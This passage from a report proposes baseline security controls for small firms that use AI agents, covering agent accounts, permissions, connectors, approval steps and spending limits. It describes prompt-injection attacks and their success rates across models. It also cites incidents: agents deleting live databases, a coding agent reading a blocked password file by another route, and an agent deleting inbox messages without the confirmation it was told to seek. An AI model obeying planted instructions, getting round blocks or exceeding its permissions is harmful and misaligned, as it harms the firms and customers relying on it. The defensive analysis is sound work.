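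AIUC-1 may soon become more common. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, announced a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 report, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027. Software suppliers already commission SOC 2 reports to satisfy large customers, so the combined certification will probably reach those suppliers first.

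### Standards and official guidance

ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI roughly what ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. It sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organization manages AI, and an outside body can certify that the organization meets them. Schellman contrasts it with AIUC-1, which covers whether a particular agent is properly controlled. The two can overlap, and KPMG holds both certifications. Like ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to work out its own risks, which is a drawback for small firms. CyberSmart considers it a bigger commitment than many small users of ready-made AI need at first, which seems right.

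The European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, its baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, in December 2025. It grew out of a British code of practice with 13 principles, which covers risk assessment, supply chains, documentation, testing, monitoring and incidents. The word "baseline" may mislead a small firm that rents an agent, because the requirements cover an AI system's whole life, including design and development, and such a firm does little of that work. A supplier could use the standard to show that it has done its share of the security work.

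In 2025, Singapore extended its own Cyber Essentials mark, a baseline certificate for small firms, to cover AI. Adding AI to an existing mark is cheaper than setting up a new scheme, and firms would see the new questions when they renew. The risk is that the mark covers AI only as software to protect from intruders, which does little about mistakes an agent makes with its own login.

Singapore has a separate document for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which it updated in May 2026. CyberSmart highlights its emphasis on limited authority, points at which a human must approve an action, and controls throughout the agent's life. These measures are close to what is needed to prevent failures like those at PocketOS and SaaStr. But the framework is guidance, so a firm that follows it gets nothing to show a customer.

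Australia made a revision much like Britain's when it condensed the ten "guardrails" of its Voluntary AI Safety Standard into six essential practices in its Guidance for AI Adoption. Two governments have therefore concluded that their first versions were too demanding for ordinary businesses. But a practice such as keeping human control over AI is still an aim rather than a setting that an assessor can check.

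### Should small firms give agents only low-risk work?

The joint guidance from the six cyber security agencies, the source of the five risk types described earlier, recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks, and an appendix sets out what an organization should have in place first. Britain's NCSC gave similar advice in May 2026. According to CyberSmart's summary, organizations should start with limited, lower-risk uses, give the agent the least access it needs, and remain able to contain it. An organization that can't understand, monitor or contain what an agent does is not ready to use one.

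This is sensible advice for a firm's first agent. Dave Sellick, who runs an accounting firm with about 50 small clients, told the Business and Trade Committee that letting AI run financial work from start to finish is a significant risk because its answers are plausible but not necessarily correct. Sellick admitted not wanting AI to replace accountants, but also reported using these tools for up to twelve hours a day. Most of the firm's clients still use chatbots, which suggests that many small firms are following the agencies' advice without having heard of it.

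Sellick prefers to have AI write ordinary software, which then does the same thing every time. The twelve-person firm could get a small program that matches invoices to orders, and have a person make the payments. The firm would then not use an agent in its daily work, but an agent would still build the program, and SaaStr lost its live database while an agent was building an app.

As a permanent rule, though, "low-risk tasks only" has two problems, the first being that firms will not keep to it. An agent that makes payments saves more time than one that only prepares them, so a firm that has watched its agent prepare payments successfully for three months will be tempted to let it make them too. A certificate available only for low-risk uses would then exclude the firms whose customers have the most reason to ask for one.

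The other problem is that a task can look harmless even when the agent's access is dangerous. Booking a gym class and the routine coding job at PocketOS both looked low-risk, but in both cases the harm came from something the agent could reach while doing the work. Sorting mail also looks low-risk, but if the agent's login can also send messages and read password-reset emails, a planted instruction could do a great deal of damage.

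The agencies know this, since their guidance also stresses privileges. A baseline should probably give more weight to an agent's access than to its task. Nearly every firm would answer yes to "Does the agent do only low-risk work?", but a firm can answer "What is the most it could spend, send or delete?" with a list that an assessor can check. The NCSC's test of readiness is useful in the same way if a scheme concentrates on containment. Even large companies don't fully understand how an agent's model reaches a decision, and a firm of twelve never will, but the small firm can cap the loss from a bad decision at £500.

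### How the attempts compare

| Scheme or document | Who is assessed | Number of requirements | Who checks | Cost to the firm | Are agents covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Management Essentials (dropped) | Any organization that develops or uses AI | 54 questions | Nobody outside the firm | Staff time | Not specifically |
| Responsible AI Essentials (proposed) | Small firms that use AI | To be decided | An independent auditor, after self-assessment | To be decided | In CyberSmart's version |
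| AIUC-1 | A specific agent, usually a supplier's | Requirements in six areas | AIUC tests the agent; an auditor reviews the evidence | Fees and four to eight weeks of work | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organization's management of AI | Depends partly on the firm's own risks | An outside certification body | Audit fees and a management system to maintain | If the firm identifies them as a risk |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and deployers of AI systems | 13 principles in the British code behind it | Depends on who requires it | Depends on the system | As one kind of AI system |
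| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody | Guidance, not a fixed list | Nobody | Staff time | Yes |
| Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption | Nobody | Six practices | Nobody | Staff time | As part of AI in general |
| The six agencies' joint guidance | Nobody | Recommendations and an appendix of prerequisites | Nobody | Staff time | Yes |

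## What should an agent be allowed to reach?

The joint guidance from the six cyber security agencies contains more than a hundred recommendations, from keeping a list of agents to requiring cryptographic proof that nobody has altered each agent's code. A firm with twelve people might manage half a dozen of them. A baseline therefore needs a test for deciding which good recommendations to leave out, like the one GCHQ had for Cyber Essentials, and access controls are a good place to try it.

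### A test for each candidate

A control should enter the baseline only if it meets four conditions:

- It addresses a common failure.
- A non-specialist can apply it, using settings that the product already has.
- An outsider can check it from a screenshot or a short demonstration.
- It holds even if the model misbehaves.

Nobody has incident rates for agents, so "common" has to mean that the failure has been documented or clearly follows from how agents work. The second and third conditions keep the certificate affordable.

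The fourth condition is specific to agents. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing consensus among companies such as Microsoft and Cisco that software outside the model should decide whether each action goes ahead, because the model's own reasoning varies from one run to the next. The alternative is to give the model the rules and rely on it to follow them. The designers of A2AS, a framework that does this, acknowledge that the model may misread the rules or comply only partly. Outside enforcement need not slow an agent down. In preliminary measurements, a prototype by Joshi and colleagues checked an action in less than ten milliseconds. The more important drawback is that a rule may block legitimate work by mistake.

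A small firm won't install a policy engine, but the permission settings in its existing software already work as a crude one. If its accounting software doesn't let the agent's login delete records, the agent can't delete them, whatever the model outputs.

Several popular recommendations fail the test. Written instructions to the agent fail the fourth condition, as PocketOS and SaaStr found. Filters for planted instructions can miss some of them. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026) recommends that small businesses watch each agent for departures from its normal behavior, but this requires someone who knows what normal looks like and has time to respond to alerts. These measures may still be worth having, but a certificate shouldn't depend on them.

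### A list of agents, each with an owner

A list of agents prevents nothing by itself, so strictly it fails the fourth condition too. The baseline still includes it because nobody can apply or check the other controls without knowing which agents exist.

For a firm of twelve, the list probably needs only one line per agent: the agent's name and supplier, the person responsible for it, what it can read, what it can change, and which logins it holds. The line should name a specific person, because if it says "the office", no one will notice when the agent is no longer needed. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a longer "minimal" set of governance measures for small and medium-sized companies, which includes an agent register, a business owner, a technical owner, a risk classification, a data classification and about ten other things, but the framework is conceptual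 and they have not tested it in firms.

The list also has to be accurate. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically comparing it with the agents that are actually running, and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it. A small firm can make this comparison using the page in its email or accounting software that shows connected applications. An assessor can ask for a screenshot of that page and check it against the list, which takes a few minutes and would catch an agent that somebody connected and forgot.

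### A separate account for each agent

If the office manager sets up the firm's email assistant with the manager's own login, the assistant can reach everything the manager can, perhaps including personnel files and the bank's website. If something goes wrong, the firm won't be able to tell from its records whether the manager or the assistant did it. To cut the assistant off quickly, the firm would have to lock out the manager as well.

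Giving the agent its own account solves all of these problems and lets the firm give it narrower permissions. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organizations could not clearly distinguish what their agents did from what people did. The Cyber Readiness Institute suggests that small businesses ask a supplier whether the agent has its own identity or uses the customer's.

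Some products will run the agent under the account of the employee who connects it. The firm can then create an ordinary user account for the agent, with no administrator rights, for the price of an extra subscription. If the product doesn't allow that, the firm should connect the agent through the employee with the least access who can still do the job. An assessor can check either arrangement from the list of users. The requirement for separate accounts therefore passes, but it should include this fallback so that a firm doesn't fail because of its supplier's design.

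### Reading without writing

A separate account is of little use if it can do everything. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of excessive permission: a calendar agent that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

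The simplest way to limit an agent's account is to separate read access from write access. Koch and Wellbrock describe three patterns that a firm could move through in order. A read-first agent searches, compares and drafts but can't change any system. A prepare-and-approve agent fills in the record or the email for a person to confirm. A standard-case agent handles narrowly defined routine cases alone and hands off every exception.

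Read-only access stops an agent from deleting customer records by mistake, and an assessor can check it by watching someone logged in to the agent's account try to edit one. It is easy to explain because most owners already understand the difference between viewing a file and editing it. But an agent that can read confidential files and use the web can still leak them. The requirement should be that an agent can change only the systems its task requires it to change, and read only the folders and mailboxes its task requires it to read.

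### Keys that expire

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the task is complete, and the Cyber Readiness Institute gives small businesses similar advice.

A stolen key is much less useful to a thief if it stops working after an hour. Expiry does little about an agent's own mistakes, because an agent can do damage long before the key expires. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. The firm often can't control how long its keys last either, because the supplier decides how long a connection lasts and many connections renew automatically. A director who states on a form that the firm's keys are short-lived may therefore be guessing.

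This control, as specialists usually word it, therefore fails the second condition, but a less demanding version passes. In that version, the firm deletes any key or connection that no agent on its list currently needs, sets an expiry date where the product offers one, and keeps keys out of files that agents can open. This would have covered the token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file. An assessor can see active keys in most products' settings but can't realistically check every file for stray ones.

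### Approved connectors and add-ons only

Agents reach other systems through connectors, and many of these now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets one connector work with several assistants. Before MCP, an engineer usually had to read the technical documents and build each connector, but now an employee can install one in minutes.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) collects early security incidents. An unofficial connector for the email service Postmark secretly gave attackers a copy of every email it sent. A connector package with more than 437,000 downloads had a flaw that let a malicious server run code on the user's computer. A bug in the project-management company Asana's own connector exposed some customers' data to others. The three researchers work for companies that sell security or compliance products, but these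 are specific published incidents. The Postmark case is also a real example of a malicious add-on, which the joint guidance had to illustrate with invented scenarios.

Neither popularity nor a directory listing is good evidence that a connector is safe. The official MCP registry listed connectors without reviewing their code or scanning them for malware, and developers only had to prove that they owned a web domain or code repository. When Errico and colleagues wrote, Slack had no official connector, but anyone could install two unofficial ones with official-sounding names. A developer can also change a connector after people already trust it.

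A firm of twelve people can't inspect code, so "vet every add-on" fails the second condition. The firm can follow a cruder rule: use only connectors that come from the agent's supplier or from the company whose service they connect to, and let only one named person add them. This rule would have excluded the Postmark impostor, though the Asana bug shows that official connectors have faults too. The requirement should also prevent the agent's account from installing anything, because otherwise the agent could add connectors itself. An assessor can compare the approved list with the connectors switched on.

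### Keeping tests away from live systems

The Cyber Readiness Institute recommends testing with "dummy data", invented records with the same structure as the real ones. Tests have to be kept separate from real logins as well as real data, since PocketOS's agent was working in a practice copy when it found a live token.

In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison likewise advises that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to accounts that are separate from the live business and have strict spending limits. An agent may also look for credentials it isn't supposed to see. In a demonstration Willison describes, Google's Antigravity coding tool blocked its agent from opening a protected file of passwords the normal way, but the agent found another way to read it.

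Many small firms have no test system and never will, because they rent all their software. This control should apply only to firms whose agents write or change software. Other firms can at least test a new agent on a copied folder or a spare mailbox. For the firms it covers, the control meets all four conditions, since an assessor can ask to see which database the agent's login opens.

### Why combinations matter

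Each of these controls covers one permission at a time. That isn't enough against prompt injection, because permissions that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together.

The model receives the owner's request, a customer's email and a sentence hidden in an attached document as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which to obey. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that together let an outsider steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The attacker places an instruction in the untrusted content that directs the agent to send out the private data. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three capabilities is missing.

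An email assistant can have all three. Anyone can give it text to read by sending a message, the mailbox contains private correspondence, and the assistant can send email.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
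- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes as well as sending messages. This difference matters for the twelve-person firm, whose invoice agent could pay a thief without leaking any data.

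Meta applies the rule to an email assistant and offers three ways to make it safe. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, have no access to real private data, or send new messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The third is usually the practical choice for an office, which can't refuse mail from strangers because some of them are new customers.

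### How often planted instructions still work

Models have improved a great deal, and some of the best results look close to immunity. But they are not immune, so it still matters what an agent can reach.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests of the three GPT-5.6 models, attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol. Attacks hidden in outside content, the kind an office agent faces, succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, depending on the model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the later GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to hidden ones, so 2.87% of hidden attacks still succeeded.

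Anthropic has reported even lower rates. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model.

*FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, is the most useful outside comparison. It adds attacks to realistic professional tasks from an existing benchmark, GDPval, and counts how often an attacker achieves a goal such as stealing data or tampering with a system. The attacks are modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers had found in real products.

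| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming results and set out to build attacks that beat the leading models, so ordinary criminals would probably succeed less often. The ranking near the top is also uncertain, since the margins of error for the first three models overlap. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too wide to be chance, and a firm that can choose its model should take it into account. Newer models aren't always safer, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3.

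Opus 5 appears in several of these tests, with rates of 0%, 2.0% and 10.0%. These figures can all be correct because each test used different attacks and tasks. The gap is wider in a newer dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack it in a mode where an automatic safety check replaces most requests for permission, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for that mode, and it worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. The first test ran 72 prepared scenarios ten times each, while Rehberger was free, as real attackers are, to look for a weakness that the scenarios had missed.

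Attackers can also keep trying. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through the screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. As a rough illustration, if each email containing a planted instruction had an independent 2.87% chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 emails. Real attempts aren't independent, since an email that fails once may fail every time, but sending 24 emails costs almost nothing.

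Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the other 5%. That is a good reason not to base a certificate on such protections, but they can still be worth using. Small firms mostly face attackers who haven't singled them out and will move on if an attack fails, so cutting the success rate from 30% to 3% would protect many of them. Firms also can't readily compare products by their published scores. In spring 2026, by VentureBeat's count, Anthropic published prompt injection results for four kinds of use and OpenAI for one, while Google published none for its Gemini 3 models.

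Researchers have also tried to design agents so that a planted instruction can't trigger a forbidden action even when the model tries to follow it. Willison thinks one such design, CaMeL, is promising, but points out that these methods are for people who build agents. They don't help an office that combines ready-made tools.

### Objections to counting capabilities

The Rule of Two, which allows an agent any two of three capabilities, is easy to remember, and that makes it attractive for a questionnaire. But Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, calls it a good step with "some faulty logic" and argues that it falls short in Meta's own email example.

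One weakness of the rule is that it covers only planted instructions. PocketOS's agent had sensitive access and could make changes, but there is no sign that it was reading anything from an attacker, so it could have satisfied the rule and still deleted the database. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the things the rule does not address, and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

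The rule may also exclude the most valuable work. The invoice agent can't do its job without reading documents from outsiders, seeing the firm's accounts and making payments. Such an agent needs an outside check on its payments, so the rule becomes a way to decide which agents need closer control rather than a ban.

It is also hard to tell whether an agent can communicate externally. Loading a picture from a website can send information out, and so can clicking a link. Willison describes how researchers showed in May 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval, and that opening one of those messages could leak links to the user's files. An owner who had checked that the agent couldn't write to strangers would have wrongly thought it was safe. A questionnaire should therefore ask about specific settings, such as whether web access is off,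 rather than whether the agent "can communicate externally".

Finally, a firm can split the three capabilities between two agents and accidentally recombine them. If one agent reads strangers' emails and writes summaries to a shared folder, and a second agent reads the folder and makes payments, a planted instruction may pass from the first to the second. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of one can affect both. The baseline should treat anything an agent writes after reading outsiders' text as untrusted too.

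### An email assistant, before and after

Suppose the twelve-person firm uses an assistant to sort incoming mail, draft replies and file invoices. The office manager connected it in an afternoon and granted the permissions it requested.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The office manager's login | Its own account, without administrator rights |
| Mail it can read | Every mailbox the manager can open | The shared orders and invoices mailbox |
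| Sending | Anyone, without a check | Saves drafts; a person sends them |
| Deleting | Any message, permanently | Can move messages between folders only |
| Files | The whole shared drive | One folder for invoices |
| Web access | Unrestricted | Off |
| Add-ons | Any employee can install them | Two approved connectors; only the owner can add more |

Before the change, one email from a stranger could have made the assistant search the manager's mail and send the results anywhere. Afterwards, the assistant still reads strangers' text and sees customers' correspondence, so it keeps two of the three capabilities but has lost the third. An attacker could still make it write a misleading draft or put an invoice in the wrong folder, and the firm would rely on whoever presses "send" to catch the misleading draft.

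The burden here is modest. If the assistant writes 30 drafts a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, the firm spends ten minutes a day checking them. It also loses automatic replies outside working hours, although an ordinary out-of-office message can partly replace them. Turning off web access may be a bigger inconvenience, because the assistant can no longer look up a delivery or a supplier's address. A firm that needs these lookups could give them to a second assistant with no access to the mailbox.

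The firm should also send password-reset messages and payroll correspondence to a different mailbox. This costs nothing and needs no cooperation from the supplier.

### Which products allow these limits

Products differ a good deal in how much of this a customer can set. ChatGPT has one of the clearest settings, Lockdown Mode, which Willison reports reached self-serve Business accounts in June 2026. It restricts the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker, using fixed rules instead of another AI model's judgement. OpenAI says planted instructions can still reach ChatGPT and distort its answers. A setting like this suits a baseline well because a director can turn it on and an assessor can see that it is on.

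Elsewhere the customer mostly depends on the supplier's choices. By default, Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed outgoing web traffic only to approved addresses, but in January 2026 PromptArmor found a way to send files out through one of them. Salesforce added a list of trusted addresses to Agentforce after researchers showed that customer data could leak. With Notion's agents, launched in September 2025, individual users decided which outside services to connect, and Willison doubted that they would understand the risk. Among tools for developers, Railway's narrower tokens and Replit's separate databases now cover part of the list.

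Suppliers change these settings every few months, so a baseline should describe the result instead of naming products, and let the firm reach it however it can. A firm whose email assistant has no setting to turn off sending can still choose which mailbox to connect. If the firm can't limit the assistant at all, it can keep the assistant away from anything private.

### The controls that pass

| Requirement | What an assessor would look at | Does it hold if the model misbehaves? |
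|---|---|---|
| The firm lists every agent, with a named owner, its logins, and what it can read and change | The list, next to the page of connected applications | Not by itself; the other controls depend on it |
| Each agent has its own account without administrator rights, or uses the least powerful login that works | The list of users and their roles | Yes |
| Each agent can read and change only what its task requires | The permissions page, or an attempted edit from the agent's account | Yes |
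| The firm removes keys and connections that no listed agent needs, and keeps keys out of files agents can open | The list of active keys | Yes, for keys the firm has removed |
| Agents use only approved connectors from their supplier or the connected service, and only a named person can add more | The connectors switched on, and who may change them | Yes, if the agent's account can't install any |
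| Agents that write or change software have no live logins within reach | Which database the agent's login opens | Yes, for the logins the firm has removed |
| An agent that reads outsiders' text and sees private data can't send messages or make changes without a check outside the agent | The answers to three yes-or-no questions, and the setting that blocks or holds the action | Yes, for the channels the setting covers |

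## Which actions need approval or a spending limit?

Even with narrow access, the twelve-person firm's agent can still pay invoices, because that is its job. To stop a wrong payment, the firm can require a person's approval or have the bank enforce a spending limit. Approval works for any kind of action but depends on someone reviewing requests attentively, while a spending limit works without anyone watching but covers only money.

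### How approval works

An agent with an approval step shows a person the action it proposes and waits for them to allow or refuse it. Some products let the owner set a rule for each type of action: allow it, ask first, or block it. Others have a separate AI model review each action and ask a person only when the action looks risky.

Software outside the agent has to enforce the pause for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when told to.

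### How often people say yes

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than one of many requests to run a command.

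Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one ordinary approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most approvals with automated review, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so an owner guarding the firm's own bank account may well do better. The decline is more informative than the average because the testers had just as little at stake at the start of a session.

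People did better in Yan's experiment, which is closer to office work. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions and let the rest through. Only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels, and about a third allowed a permanent deletion or a $25 lounge pass, but 88% allowed a call to the airport. It probably helped that there were only 18 requests, all in plain language.

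Yan had another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When the assistant then asked about actions nobody had requested, they approved two-thirds, and they blocked fewer such actions overall than the people who reviewed every action one by one. Some of this group joined later without random assignment, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, "ask" often just postpones a decision. If an agent never needs to delete anything, the firm should remove that permission instead of asking a busy person to refuse each time.

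Mistakes are especially hard to catch when the work looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used an agent whose code sometimes passed the automatic checks despite containing a defect. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and when they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a task that had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a successful task came in between. These samples are small, but the results fit the decline that Anthropic measured. A firm could try to keep approvers alert by occasionally including a false invoice among the real ones, which would also show whether they open the invoices.

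### Which few actions to ask about

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a safeguard that refers five hundred actions a day to a person works less well than one that refers five, because each request uses up some of the person's limited attention. The firm should therefore use that attention for actions where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

Few actions may need approval or a spending limit. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million agent actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share is probably higher in an office, because almost half of those actions came from software engineering. Suppose the invoice agent takes 200 steps a day, mostly opening and matching documents, and eight of them are payments. At about eight seconds per decision, the speed of participants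 in Yan's study, the director would need 27 minutes a day to approve all 200 steps, and the later approvals would be worth little. Approving only the payments would take eight minutes at a minute each, which is enough time to open each invoice.

For a small firm, the list could be:

- payments above a set amount, and any payment to a new payee or to changed bank details
- permanent deletions
- contracts, orders and other commitments
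- messages to customers and other outsiders
- changes to somebody else's booking, order or account

Official and industry advice to small businesses is similar. The Cyber Readiness Institute recommends human approval for emails to customers, financial transactions and deletions, and Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* recommends it for any action that is hard to undo. Contracts are on the list because an agreement can bind the firm before any payment. The last item is based on the Melbourne gym case, where an agent removed another customer from a waiting list.

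The rule also matches how people think about permissions. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo an action, and the paper recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions. For example, moving a file to a recycle bin needs no approval because anyone can move it back.

### What the approver must see

A longer explanation from the agent doesn't necessarily help the person checking its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart contained only two. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully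 more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

An approval request should show the current details held in the system that will carry out the action, along with the original documents. For a payment, the approver needs to see the payee, account number, amount, invoice and order, and a warning if the bank details have changed. For a message, the approver needs the recipients, full text and attachments. For a deletion, the approver should see which records will be deleted and whether a copy exists. For a contract, the approver should see the full terms and the total the firm is committing to.

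A planted instruction can distort the agent's summary as easily as its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also calls for an explicit, recorded decision before the agent resumes. In a small firm, the agent must therefore not be able to use the approver's login, or it could approve its own payments. There should also be no button that approves many invoices at once.

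### Can another AI do the approving?

The evidence so far suggests that an automated reviewer is better than a tired person at routine checks. In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. When it missed one, the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

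The baseline could let a firm use automated review for routine steps while requiring a person to approve every action on the list. It would have to state this rule because suppliers change their defaults. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making automated review the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. If a firm relied on the old default, it could truthfully tell an assessor in September that a person approved every action, but that could be false by November.

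### Setting a spending limit

An agent costs money to run, and it may also be able to spend the firm's money. The $1,000 that Maxio's agent wasted over a weekend was a running cost, whereas payment of a false invoice would come out of the firm's bank account. The firm has to limit these separately, since a cap at the bank doesn't limit the AI supplier's bill.

For each agent, the firm would:

1. List every way it can cost money: AI suppliers, cloud services, cards, bank accounts and orders on credit.
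2. Work out what each normally costs in a week or month.
3. Set a hard limit a little above that, at an amount the firm could afford to lose.
4. Turn off automatic refills and overdrafts.
5. Make sure that only a person can raise the limit, using a login the agent can't reach.

### Limits on running costs

A spending alert and a hard limit can look almost identical on a settings page. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that OpenAI refuses requests beyond the monthly figure only if the customer also switches on enforcement. A hard limit can cover the whole organization or one project. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists limits for a single key, which would let a firm cap each agent separately.

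A provider can also change what the same setting does. Willison (2024) welcomed a new monthly cap from OpenAI that rejected requests once a project exceeded it. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes wording that describes a monthly budget as only a "soft" threshold, with requests continuing after it is exceeded. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, reports that OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in 2026 and restored them in July. A firm that set a cap in 2024 and never checked it again may have had only an alert for part of that time.

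Google offers a similar choice, but Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists several restrictions. Each cap covers one service in one project, and servers or storage already running still cost money. Customers who buy through a reseller can't use the caps, which could exclude a small firm whose managed service provider resells Google's services.

Hard limits also take time to work. Google's project caps have a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for any excess, according to its *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. The financial firm's ledger agent, which ran up about $50,000 in under an hour, would have spent more than $8,000 in that time. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports reaching €1,006.55 after setting a €600 monthly limit. That is one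 customer's account, but it is a good reason to set the limit well below the amount that would cause financial difficulty.

A prepaid balance without automatic refills is probably the simplest option for a small firm, because OpenAI refuses requests once the credits run out. Firms with a ChatGPT business workspace can set monthly limits for each user. On plans with shared credits, they can also set extra usage to zero, which blocks new requests that need credits once the pool is empty. Each of these controls covers only one supplier's bill, as Baker points out, so a firm with $200 caps at three suppliers could lose $600.

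### Sixty hours without anyone watching

Suppose a fault or a planted instruction makes the invoice agent send six wrong payments an hour, each for £200, starting at nine on Friday evening. Nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, 60 hours later. By then the agent has made 360 payments totalling £72,000, if the account held that much.

| Control on the account | Most the firm can lose over the weekend |
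|---|---|
| None | £72,000 |
| An email alert at £500, which somebody reads on Monday | £72,000 |
| A £500 limit on each payment | £72,000, or £180,000 if every payment is for £500 |
| A £500 weekly hard limit | £500, or £1,000 if the week resets on Sunday night |

A limit on each payment doesn't help here because every payment is below it. The weekly limit provides nearly all the protection. With payments of £200, the loss would be £400, since the bank would refuse the third payment. If the weekly limit resets at midnight on Sunday, the agent can spend another £500 before anyone arrives, so the firm should choose a reset during working hours if it can.

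The most a firm can lose through one account is the smallest of three amounts: the balance available, the spending limit per period multiplied by the number of periods the fault lasts, and what the agent could spend at full speed before someone notices. The firm adds up these results for all its accounts. The first two amounts come from settings and balances, but the third is largely a guess, so a hard limit makes the calculation much more reliable.

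### Cards, payees and separate accounts

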